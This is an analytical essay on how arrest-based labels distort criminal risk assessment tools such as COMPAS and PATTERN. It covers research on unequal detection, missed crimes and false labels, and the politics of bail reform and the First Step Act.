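In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that officials in Broward County, Florida, used. It raised the objection about false positives that von Hirsch had made against preventive confinement, but with the figures divided by race. Of the defendants the tool rated likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. Among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants had received high scores almost twice as often as white defendants. White defendants were more likely to receive a low score and then be arrested.

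The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. In its view, Black and white defendants with the same score should have about the same chance of a new arrest, a property called calibration. A related property, predictive parity, requires that the same share of high scorers in each group go on to be arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note that COMPAS satisfied both, and that later researchers proved an imperfect tool cannot combine predictive parity with equal error rates when the groups' recorded rates differ.

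The proof takes a few lines. Let *r* be a group's recorded rate of rearrest, *s* the share of its rearrested members who had high scores, and *v* the share of its high scorers who are rearrested. Among *N* people, the tool correctly flags *s*·*r*·*N*. These people are a fraction *v* of everyone flagged, so the tool wrongly flags *s*·*r*·*N*·(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the (1 − *r*)·*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

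*s* · *r*/(1 − *r*) · (1 − *v*)/*v*

A risk score's false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom it flagged as high risk. If the score flags the same share of rearrested people in two groups, and the same share of flagged people are rearrested in each, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false positive rate. In ProPublica's data, 51.4 percent of Black defendants and 39.4 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If 61 percent of flagged defendants in each group are rearrested, and the score is assumed to flag 60 percent of rearrested defendants in each, the false positive rates are 41 percent for Black defendants and 25 percent for white defendants.

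Every figure in this dispute came from rearrest data, which both sides treated as an accurate record of reoffending. ProPublica wrote of people who "re-offend" but counted arrests. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation did the same when it defended COMPAS, arguing that Black defendants reoffended more often and therefore had more of the traits the tool looks for. It accepted the arrest figures, though a conservative worried about missed crimes might have objected that they were too low for everyone.

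Even the main correction to ProPublica's data kept new arrests as the label. Matias Barenstein's *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff only to people without a new arrest, which left too many people with one in the data. Fixing this lowered the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, since the first is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the second only among people who were.

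The proof also concerns recorded rates. If two groups reoffend equally often and differ only in how often the police catch them, a tool could mathematically meet both standards for actual reoffending, so the conflict between the standards would come from the labels.

### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how such a difference in labels can grow. Police departments use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will happen and decide where to send officers. Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with a survey-based estimate of local drug use. Recorded crimes were concentrated in a few neighborhoods, but estimated drug use was much more widespread. The algorithm sent officers back to the neighborhoods that already had the most records.

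An example with invented numbers shows the feedback. Two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but the files contain 60 offenses from the first and 40 from the second. Ordinary policing finds 10 offenses a month in each. The department sends an extra patrol to whichever district has more offenses on file, and the patrol finds another 20 a month. After six months the files contain 240 offenses from the first district and 100 from the second. The first district's share has risen from 60 to 71 percent, and the forecasts will look correct to anyone who checks them against the files.

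The complaint here is about unequal detection, not false labels, as is much of the criticism of these tools usually associated with the left. Someone with the opposite political sympathies could accept the whole simulation and conclude that the second district needs more police.

How far the result extends beyond drugs depends on how police learn of a crime. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) distinguish crimes that people report from crimes that officers discover, such as drug possession and drunk driving. Extra patrols find more drugs but have much less effect on how many people report a burglary.

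### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers who test risk tools count only arrests for violence, because officers have less discretion over an assault than over marijuana possession. The racial makeup of violent offenders in victims' reports also roughly matches that of the people arrested. Fogliato and colleagues examined whether arrests reliably measure violent offending, using incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often the police made an arrest.

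| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders (%) | Arrest rate, Black offenders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57 | 43 |
| All | 3,479,346 | 56 | 42 |

For every type of offense, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. One would expect the opposite if the police caught Black offenders more often for the same conduct.

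Most of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. Police made arrests in 26 percent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each city, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies, which generally arrested white offenders at higher rates.

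Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The first explanation describes racism that leads to missed cases, so criticism of racist policing can concern too few arrests as well as too many.

The study does not establish that an offender's race causes or prevents an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for weapons, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender and other circumstances. The remaining association with race was small for assault and somewhat larger for robbery, and its direction depended on which incidents they included. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, but this difference shrank or reversed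 when the victim was Black. Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger had earlier compared Black and white people who committed a crime together, which holds the circumstances constant. They found that the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested.

The FBI data also cover only crimes the police know about, so the true arrest rates are probably lower than those in the table. Most Hispanic people appear in the files as white. Some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make them look more effective than they are. The files do not identify wrongful arrests, so the study measures missed cases but not false labels.

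A tool that learned from these arrests would underestimate the danger of assault more in Memphis than in Nashville. It would underestimate the danger from sex offenders even more. The police made an arrest in only about a quarter of the rapes they knew about, so a man who commits another rape will usually be counted as not having reoffended.

### Filling in the unrecorded offenses

Fogliato also worked on the 2023 study by Zilka and colleagues, whose result was closer to what critics of the tools expected. Using court records from 1992 to 2012 from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, they calculated scores on four tools for 10,000 people picked at random. Two were scales from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, for any new arrest and for a new arrest for a violent offense. The others were Virginia's pretrial tool and a British scale that predicts reconviction.

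They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and broad age group who had similar arrest records. The Black people in these groups scored higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range. The tools looked nearly even-handed on this evidence.

Zilka and colleagues then estimated the offenses missing from the records. For each type of crime and each demographic group, they divided the number of arrests by the share of crimes that lead to an arrest, much as Blumstein and Cohen had done for robbery. The rates for drugs and drunk driving came from a national survey in which people report their own conduct. The rates for theft, robbery, assault and sex offenses came from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered. In a simulation, they distributed the missing offenses at random within each group, giving more to people already arrested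 for the same crime.

Finally, they repeated the comparison, this time matching people on all their offenses, recorded and simulated.

| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests (% of range) | Black–white gap, matched on estimated offenses (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
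| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps grew severalfold but are still modest as a share of each scale. On the Public Safety Assessment's 1-to-6 scale for any arrest, a gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point. That could matter for a defendant close to a threshold but not for most others. Zilka and colleagues suspect that drug and drunk-driving offenses explain much of the gap on this scale, because these offenses are common and police are more likely to arrest Black men than white men for them.

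For Hispanic people, however, the gap stayed around 1 percent or less on every tool, although they also had higher arrest rates than white people for several crimes. The victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to give a reliable arrest rate, so Zilka and colleagues used the rate for white offenders for crimes with victims. The small gap may therefore reflect missing data rather than equal treatment.

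The study has other weaknesses. It applied national arrest rates to a single county, although local rates can differ widely, as they do between Memphis and Nashville. Zilka and colleagues also had to assume how unrecorded crimes are distributed among people with arrest records, because no data exist on this. The Black–white gap persisted under all of the many alternative assumptions they tried. The method also treats every arrest as a real crime, so if the police wrongly arrest Black people more often, the true gap is larger than the estimate.

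Detection can be unequal in opposite directions for drug crimes and violent crimes, so the two studies can both be right. A tool that combines every kind of arrest also combines these differences, and the result depends on which crimes are most common in the records.

### When to leave out the neighborhood

Someone building a tool could respond to unequal detection by removing the facts that reflect it. In their earlier simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that a model that ignores a person's neighborhood can predict crime better than one that uses it, even though it predicts arrests worse. They also proved that leaving out a fact improves the prediction of true offending if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, that fact is associated with more arrests but less true offending, or the reverse. The proof covers models in which the fact raises or lowers the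 score by a fixed amount. If the label errors are purely random, however, extra information generally helps.

They applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The smaller model used a person's age and number of past arrests. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew which of these people had gone on to commit crimes, the researchers simulated reoffending by giving each person a probability that depended on age, past arrests and an adjustment, *ρ*, for heavily policed districts.

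In their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 percent chance of reoffending outside those districts. If *ρ* is −0.5, the same person has a 31 percent chance inside one, because two arrests there suggest fewer actual crimes. If *ρ* is 0.5, the chance inside one is 55 percent. The smaller model did better whenever *ρ* was negative, and the larger model did better once *ρ* was positive enough.

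The arrest files do not contain the value of *ρ*. Critics who think heavily policed districts are much like others will want to leave the district out, while those who think the police are there because more people commit crimes will want to keep it in.

Some American health systems offer extra care to the patients an algorithm expects to cost the most, although the aim is to help those who will be sickest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic dataset that imitates real patient records. One model used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these sicker patients, however many places the program had, and it also selected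 more Black patients. The researchers could compare the models this way only because the data recorded patients' later health as well as their bills.

### The case for fearing missed crimes

While researchers studied whom the police catch too often, other writers argued that the police catch far too few people. In August 2021 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, complained of a "de-incarceration crisis" and argued that any honest discussion of imprisonment must begin with unreported and unsolved crimes. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2021), victims reported 41 percent of violent crimes and 32 percent of property crimes to the police in 2019, and the police made an arrest in 46 percent of the reported violent crimes and 14 percent of the reported burglaries and car thefts. Cotton concluded that these rates were bound to leave too few people in prison.

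More recent reporting figures are similar. In 2024 victims reported 47.9 percent of violent crimes and 30.5 percent of property crimes, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics data in the University of Texas School of Law's *Crime Without Punishment* (2026). It estimates that fewer than one violent crime in five leads to a prosecution. Cotton's figures for 2019 are consistent with this, since 46 percent of 41 percent is about 19 percent. This calculation is rough because the victim survey counts minor assaults as violent crimes and the FBI does not.

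The clearance rate is the share of known crimes that police count as solved. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by the libertarian magazine Reason, puts the rate for homicide at around 90 percent in 1960 and under 50 percent in 2020. It adds that police sometimes clear a case without arresting anyone, so the real figure is lower. The University of Texas School of Law also questions these rates because funding often depends on them, and investigations in some cities found that departments had systematically recorded serious crimes as minor ones.

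Writers on the right have also cited unreported crime to question claims that crime is falling. After several Democratic mayors celebrated falling crime in 2025, *Crime is falling, officials say*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the figures rested almost entirely on crimes that victims had reported. The Washington Examiner's *The real scandal in criminal justice is how few offenders get caught* argues that the best way to reduce crime is to catch more offenders, and that both sides should agree on the problem. This argument supports more detection but not necessarily longer sentences.

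An older article in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, applied the argument to released prisoners. It reported that 70 percent of state convicts were rearrested for a felony or serious misdemeanor within three years, and that their total crimes were "undoubtedly far higher" if one included those for which they weren't caught. The same article dismissed the idea that the justice system is biased against Black people. One writer therefore feared missed cases and rejected the complaint about unequal detection, as the political claim would predict. Cotton's statement also fits, although it concerned the size of the prison population rather than the labels in a risk tool.

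The City Journal article then proposed judging prison wardens by how many of their former inmates are rearrested. This would make wardens' careers depend on the same incomplete count the article had just criticized. Van Vechten pointed out in the 1930s that a recorded failure rate can fall because fewer people offend or because the authorities catch fewer of them. Wardens would therefore look successful if their former inmates moved to places with weak policing.

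Low clearance rates are also weaker evidence of error in rearrest labels than they seem, because clearances are counted per crime and rearrest is recorded per person. The early delinquency research showed that frequent offenders are likely to get a record even when most of their crimes go undetected. If each violent crime carries an independent 19 percent chance of arrest, someone who commits five has a 65 percent chance of at least one arrest.

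The number of reoffenders missing from arrest records also has a limit. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports that about 71 percent of people released from prison in 34 states in 2012 were arrested again within five years. Even if everyone else had secretly committed a crime, the true share of reoffenders could be at most 1.4 times the recorded share. The records could miss a much larger share of people over one year, when only 37 percent were arrested, and a larger share still for violent crime, for which only 28 percent were arrested within five years. City Journal's claim that released prisoners commit many more crimes than the records show is better supported than a claim that many more of them reoffend would have been.

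### What victim surveys can and cannot settle

Victims tell survey interviewers about crimes they never reported to the police, so surveys can correct the overall count and even reverse an apparent trend. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, violent crime reported to the police fell by 2 percent between 2021 and 2022, while the total including unreported crime rose by around 40 percent.

Surveys of crime victims can also help show whether arrests reflect the racial makeup of offenders, at least when the victim saw the offender. They provide some of the best evidence that policing alone does not explain the large share of Black people among those arrested for violence. But victims may be wrong about the offender's race, and the victims of most burglaries and car thefts never see the thief. Drug use has no victim to interview, and household surveys leave out many people who are homeless or in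 prison.

The main limitation of victim surveys is that a victim usually cannot tell an interviewer whether the attacker was on parole or what risk score he had received. A survey can estimate what share of robberies lead to an arrest, but it cannot correct the label of any particular released prisoner, and a risk tool learns from individual labels. It also cannot show that the police arrested the wrong man. Asking former prisoners about their own crimes would come closer to correcting individual labels, but it raises the same doubts about honesty as RAND's prison survey. The National Academies add that people forget minor offenses and that such interviews are expensive. Most recent studies of released prisoners do not use them.

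The National Academies' report says that an arrest without a conviction can mean that the police rounded up "the usual suspects", none of whom had committed the crime. It also notes that about 30 percent of arrests in state criminal history files have no recorded outcome, so researchers often cannot find out whether prosecutors dropped the charges. Counting only convictions, as Maltz had found, misses guilty people. The report concludes that nobody knows which of the two errors is larger, so the question remains about as open as Ohlin left it in 1951.

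However, there is now better evidence on technical violations than Ohlin had. Ryken Grattet, Joan Petersilia and Jeffrey Lin examined more than 265,000 parole violations in California in 2003 and 2004. The authorities alleged criminal conduct in about 65 percent of them, and the other 35 percent involved no crime. This supports Ohlin's suspicion that many technical violations conceal new offenses. But an allegation at a parole hearing is not a conviction, so some of the 65 percent may be false labels.

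### Does a fairer tool release more dangerous people?

The dispute about labels also affects an argument researchers have made since at least 2017: if designers make a tool treat racial groups more equally, it will predict less accurately, and courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the supposed loss is in accuracy at predicting arrests. They write that COMPAS "is not biased as a measure of rearrest" but is biased as a measure of reoffending. If the arrest labels exaggerate Black defendants' risk, a tool that predicts those labels less accurately may predict crime as well or better.

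Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reused ProPublica's data to test the effect of a fairness rule. They compared an ordinary statistical model with one that had to give low-risk ratings to nearly equal shares of Black defendants and other defendants, a standard called demographic parity. They checked both models against a two-year follow-up.

| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
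| Rated high risk, no recorded reoffense: Black | 63 | 2 |
| Rated high risk, no recorded reoffense: others | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low risk, recorded reoffense: Black | 107 | 250 |
| Rated low risk, recorded reoffense: others | 124 | 171 |

The article uses the term "false positive" inconsistently. It first defines one as a person wrongly rated high risk, but in its discussion of these counts, the term must mean a person wrongly rated low risk. The table uses the second meaning, which fits the article's explanation that harmless people became very unlikely to be rated high risk.

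Read this way, the equal-shares model spared 87 people a mistaken high rating and gave a low rating to 190 more people who later had a recorded reoffense. The follow-up data came from ProPublica, so "reoffense" again means an arrest. The experiment therefore cannot show directly that the equal-shares model predicts crime as well as the ordinary one. Whether the 190 low ratings did any harm depends on what those people actually did.

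Some people who were rated low risk and later arrested may have committed no crime, in which case the rating was correct and the arrest was a false label. Others may have committed offenses too minor to justify detention. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue persuasively that judges mainly want to know about violent crime, while COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanor or felony. This difference can matter a lot. According to the National Academies, almost half of the prisoners released in 2012 were arrested within five years for something in a miscellaneous category that includes parole violations, disorderly conduct and failure to appear in court.

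But some of the 190 may have committed serious crimes that the police would have missed if the offender had been white. An offender caught through this unequal detection has a grievance, because others escaped punishment for the same conduct, but the crime still has a victim. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people are an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offenses. These figures are good evidence that the police detect drug crime unequally, but not that the additional people arrested were innocent.

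Giving each group the same share of low-risk ratings would also be the right correction only if the groups were equally risky. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes, including violent crimes, at a significantly higher rate. The victim reports that Fogliato and colleagues discuss suggest a higher rate for violent crime, since the racial makeup of offenders in those reports roughly matches that of arrests. In the 16-state data, police were also less likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for assault and robbery. If that pattern held among the people a tool scores, correcting the tool's labels for violent crimes that led to no arrest would raise Black defendants' estimated risk relative to white defendants'. Within a single county like Broward, where everyone faces the same police agencies or neighboring ones, the correction might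 be close to zero.

The evidence supports the claim that arrest labels exaggerate the difference between Black and white defendants for drug offenses. It does not support that claim for violence, which is what Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think a judge should be trying to predict. A tool that counted only violent arrests would leave out many of the minor offenses they object to counting, but it would have fewer cases to learn from and would miss most rapes.

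## Agreement and division over bail reform and the First Step Act, 2014–2026

While researchers debated COMPAS, many states were adopting similar tools to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Under money bail, a judge sets a sum that a defendant must deposit to go home, and the court returns it if the defendant comes back for trial. Defendants who cannot afford the sum can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee to post it for them, or wait in jail. Reformers wanted judges to look at risk scores instead of setting money bail. In the 2010s, liberals and conservatives campaigned together for risk scores, as they had against parole boards in the 1970s.

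### Reasons for replacing money bail

Supporters had different reasons, but none depended on whether arrest records were accurate. Civil-rights groups objected that money bail jails people for being poor. The *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*, in the California Secretary of State's 2020 voter guide, gives the example of Kenneth Humphrey, a senior citizen accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who spent almost a year in jail awaiting trial because he could not pay. Fiscal conservatives wanted to save money. Supporters in California put the cost of jailing about 46,000 people who could not afford bail at $5 million a day, or roughly $109 each a day. Libertarians disliked locking up people whom no court had convicted. Anyone worried about crime could object that a rich defendant could buy his release however dangerous he was.

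In May 2017, five organizations of public defenders, private defense lawyers and their allies also endorsed risk tools, according to the *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019). The National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* based its case on the constitutional ban on excessive bail and the Supreme Court's principle that "liberty is the norm". This due process argument would hold even if the tools' data were perfect.

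New Jersey became the model for bail reform with a law that a Democratic legislature passed in 2014 and a Republican governor, Chris Christie, signed. According to *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments* (2020), a post on a bail agents' blog, the state adopted a risk tool partly at the urging of the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit in Baltimore. The system began in January 2017. New Jersey's courts later reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by about 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. About 14 percent of the defendants released in 2017 faced a new charge for a serious offense while awaiting trial, compared with about 13 percent in 2014.

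New charges miss released defendants who committed crimes without getting caught. But the courts were comparing two years, and unless the police had become much worse at solving crimes, a large increase in offending would have raised the second figure by more than one point. This is therefore fairly good evidence that New Jersey emptied many of its jail cells without making the average released defendant more dangerous. It does not show that the risk tool was responsible, because the state changed its bail law at the same time.

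### Civil-rights groups and researchers turn against the tools

In July 2018 more than 100 organizations signed a statement of concern about pretrial risk assessment tools. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) reports that one objection was to inaccurate data on defendants who had failed to appear in court. The tools also use missed court dates as a proxy label for flight, which is what judges want to predict. This label includes everyone who misses a hearing, even a defendant who missed it because a bus did not come.

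Many more defendants miss a court date than flee. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites data showing that only 3 percent of people released on felony charges never appear and are still missing a year later. In Kentucky, 7.5 percent of defendants with the lowest scores on the Public Safety Assessment missed court, as did 32 percent of those with the highest. The two populations differ, but if the tool is meant to predict flight, most of the missed dates in Kentucky are probably false labels.

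Conservatives also had doubts, for a different reason. That August, the opinion column *Should algorithm decide who gets criminal bail?* (Patrick, 2018) described their concern that the tools often ignored a defendant's access to a gun or the danger to family members. This complaint is about the information used in the forecast, so it would apply even if the police recorded every crime.

The most technical criticism came from researchers in computer science, law and sociology. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) told an Illinois court commission that arrest records are "both under- and over-inclusive of the true crime rate". The records leave out many crimes that lead to no arrest, but they include wrongful arrests and arrests for violations too minor to carry a jail term. Police are also more likely to arrest Black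 and Latino people than white people for the same conduct.

In their statement, Barabas and colleagues described missed cases, false labels and unequal detection, but they concluded only that the tools overestimate risk, especially for people of color. If the police miss more than half of violent crimes, the tools may also underestimate how many defendants of every race commit them.

Barabas and colleagues also argued that violence before trial is so rare that 92 percent of the people whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged for it were not arrested for a violent crime. They wrote that the tools cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, but their own figures partly contradict this, since 8 percent of flagged defendants were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A reply in Law360, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*,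 argued that the tools estimate relative risk and that researchers should test them against other measures of crime instead of discarding them.

A fourfold difference is useful for deciding whom to supervise but is a weak basis for jailing someone. As with von Hirsch's figures, accounting for undetected violence would not change this conclusion much. If the police had caught only half of the violent defendants, 84 percent of the flagged group would still have been nonviolent.

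The bail agents' blog quickly publicized the researchers' statement in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). Jeffrey Clayton, who ran a trade group for bail insurers, made a similar case to lawyers in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (2020), writing that the algorithms "actually harm defendants". His stated reason was the defendants' welfare, but his members stood to lose their business if judges stopped setting bail.

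### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute renounced pretrial risk assessment tools, which it had promoted for years. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* said the tools were built from "data reflecting structural racism and institutional inequity". The institute admitted it had heard civil-rights groups' objections about three years earlier but had been too focused on fighting money bail to listen. Some places that followed its advice had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups.

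Its longer paper that November gave reasons for each factor the tools use. Most concerned unequal detection. Black and white people use and sell drugs at about the same rates, for example, but Black people are 2.7 times as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. The paper also addressed false labels directly and gave figures, which few critics of the tools had done. Half of the people exonerated of murder, and 59 percent of those exonerated of sexual assault, are Black.

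Exonerations are good evidence that courts convict innocent people, but they do not show how often. The figure of one half establishes that Black defendants face a higher risk of wrongful conviction only if they make up less than half of all people convicted of murder. The drug figures are a better reason to distrust a tool that counts every arrest.

The institute also had a reason unrelated to labels. It had concluded that successful reforms depended on a commitment to jailing fewer people, and that a tool was unnecessary. Even perfect accuracy would not have removed this objection. Some researchers disagreed with the retreat. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) defended the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, after several prominent organizations had reversed their positions.

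### Proposition 25

In August 2018 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. According to *CA Prop 25 End Cash Bail*, a voter guide from the San Francisco policy group SPUR, a broad group of reform organizations had supported the bill until late amendments gave judges more power to hold people before trial. The bail industry collected signatures to put the law to a referendum, Proposition 25, in which a yes vote would keep the law and a no vote would repeal it.

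According to VentureBeat's *The unavoidable, glaring problem with California's Prop 25 to replace cash bail*, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the Service Employees International Union supported the law. Human Rights Watch, the state's branches of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the California Republican Party opposed it.

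The opponents gave reasons in the voter guide, in Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) and in the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020).

| Opponent | Stated reason | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huffman, California NAACP | The law would be "even more-discriminatory against African-Americans, Latinos and other minorities" | Racial bias, cause not given |
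| ACLU of Southern California | The tools are "racially and socioeconomically biased" | Racial and class bias, cause not given |
| Human Rights Watch | "racially biased risk assessment tools" and judges' "nearly unlimited discretion to incarcerate" | Racial bias and due process |
| Eric Schweitzer, California Attorneys for Criminal Justice | The law "expands the category of persons who can be held without bail" | Due process |
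| Chad Bianco, Riverside County sheriff | The law "will endanger public safety" | Release of dangerous people |
| Christine Ward, Crime Victims Alliance | Bail makes "sure defendants appear and face their day in court" | Court attendance |
| Sue Frost, Sacramento County supervisor | The law "will cost state and local governments several hundred million dollars" | Money |

None of these statements mentions undetected crime or wrongful arrest. The complaints about bias come closest to a dispute over labels. The critics most likely had unequal detection in mind as the cause, but this is an inference. The voter guide's warning about safety concerned defendants whom the police had released and rearrested within hours, so the police had recorded those offenses.

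The left was more divided than the right. Reason's *California Voters Will Decide Whether They Want To End Cash Bail* described an "odd split" between the state Democratic Party, which supported California's law to end cash bail, and many progressive activists. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch said in Bolts' *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* that the law betrayed "the stated principles of the reform movement". Other advocates shared these worries but backed the law because they thought a defeat would vindicate the bail industry and make a better reform harder to pass.

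In November 2020, 56 percent of California voters rejected the law (EPIC, *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*, 2020). Those who voted no included people who thought the risk assessment tools would jail too many defendants and people who thought they would release too many. The result kept money bail, which most of the law's civil-rights opponents also wanted to abolish.

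### The First Step Act

The federal coalition lasted longer. In December 2018 the Senate passed the First Step Act by 87 votes to 12 (Prestigiacomo, *Republican Senators Call Foul On Crime Bill*), and President Trump signed it. The act lets federal prisoners earn credits for taking part in education, drug treatment and other programs. Those whom a risk tool rates as minimum or low risk, below the threshold for medium, can use the credits to move early to home confinement or a halfway house.

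Conservative supporters presented the act as a crime-control measure. Malcolm and Tolman (2018) argued in *Why It's Not 'Soft On Crime' to Support Criminal Justice Reform* that its programs would make prisoners less likely to reoffend. Civil-rights groups were more hesitant. In May 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, urged House members to vote against the bill, partly because of the risk tool. It supported the bill only after Congress amended it, and it continued to object to the tool.

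Tom Cotton, the Republican senator who later complained of too little imprisonment, led the opposition. In *What's Really in Congress's Justice-Reform Bill*, he warned of "the future victims of these felons" and listed violent crimes that would not disqualify a prisoner from earning credits. The act, he wrote, required "extraordinary faith in the government's ability to predict" which violent felons would reoffend. He said he understood why liberals had such faith, but the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Comment Letter to Department of Justice on PATTERN First Step Act* (2019) said that algorithms based on historical trends "do not, and cannot, accurately predict crime". Cotton feared that the forecasts would lead to the release of dangerous people, while the Leadership Conference feared that they would unfairly keep people in prison.

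Conservatives argued over the act by citing individual cases. Cotton cited Wendell Callahan, who left federal prison early and murdered his girlfriend and her two children. Right on Crime, a conservative group that supported the act, replied that the Justice Department had ignored Callahan's violent history and failed to object to his release. After the act passed, TheBlaze's *Gang member released under First Step Act wanted for murder* used another case against it, but that man had left prison under a provision that shortened old crack cocaine sentences, not because of a risk score.

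Like the Chicago editorials of 1935, these warnings are about recorded crimes by known people, not undetected crimes. Right on Crime cited a three-year reconviction rate of 36 percent in Texas as a measure of success, though reconvictions miss more crime than arrests do.

### What PATTERN counts as failure

The Justice Department released the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) in July 2019. Two consultants built it from the records of 278,940 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015 (Stimson, 2020, *The First Step Act’s Risk and Needs Assessment Program*). The tool gives each prisoner two scores. One predicts any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years, excluding traffic offenses other than drunk or drugged driving. The other predicts an arrest for a suspected violent act in the same period.

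By the first definition, 44.2 percent of the people released in fiscal year 2013 failed. That figure includes people who went back to prison only for breaking a rule of supervision.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal law and policy institute, objected mainly to false labels. Its *Public Comment on PATTERN* (2019) noted that only 55 percent of felony arrests and 36 percent of misdemeanor arrests in New York City in 2018 led to a conviction. It asked the department to predict reconviction or reimprisonment instead of rearrest. Conviction rates cannot show how many of the unconvicted people were innocent, as Blumstein and Cohen had pointed out forty years earlier. But the Brennan Center also argued that most arrests are for offenses less serious than those the public fears, an objection that applies even if the people arrested were guilty.

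PATTERN classed 53 percent of Black men as high risk, compared with 29 percent of white men. The Brennan Center attributed the gap largely to criminal records that discriminatory policing had lengthened. The Leadership Conference objected more generally that using arrests to measure crime assumes that people who do the same things are arrested at the same rates.

Objections to counting arrests came from the right as well as the left. Stimson reports that the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union, called the use of arrest records "problematic" because they include cases in which prosecutors had dropped the charges. This is a complaint about false labels. FreedomWorks, a libertarian-leaning group that had backed the act, took no position on bias in its testimony and left the subject to "other partners".

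Stimson, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended PATTERN. He wrote that "the consequences can be deadly" if a tool is too lenient, and that one that is too strict keeps prisoners locked up who would obey the law. He worried most that officials would come under pressure to reduce the prison population by loosening the tool. He focused on forecasts and thresholds, and accepted rearrest as a reasonable outcome to predict.

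### The department's reply

In January 2020 the Department of Justice answered its critics in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), which explains that the department considered counting only convictions but did not have the data. Some states report arrests without saying how the cases ended, and the Bureau of Prisons estimated that half of all reconviction data was missing. Using these records anyway would have removed some false labels but made detection unequal in a new way, because a man convicted in a state with poor reporting would have counted as a success and one convicted of the same crime elsewhere as a failure.

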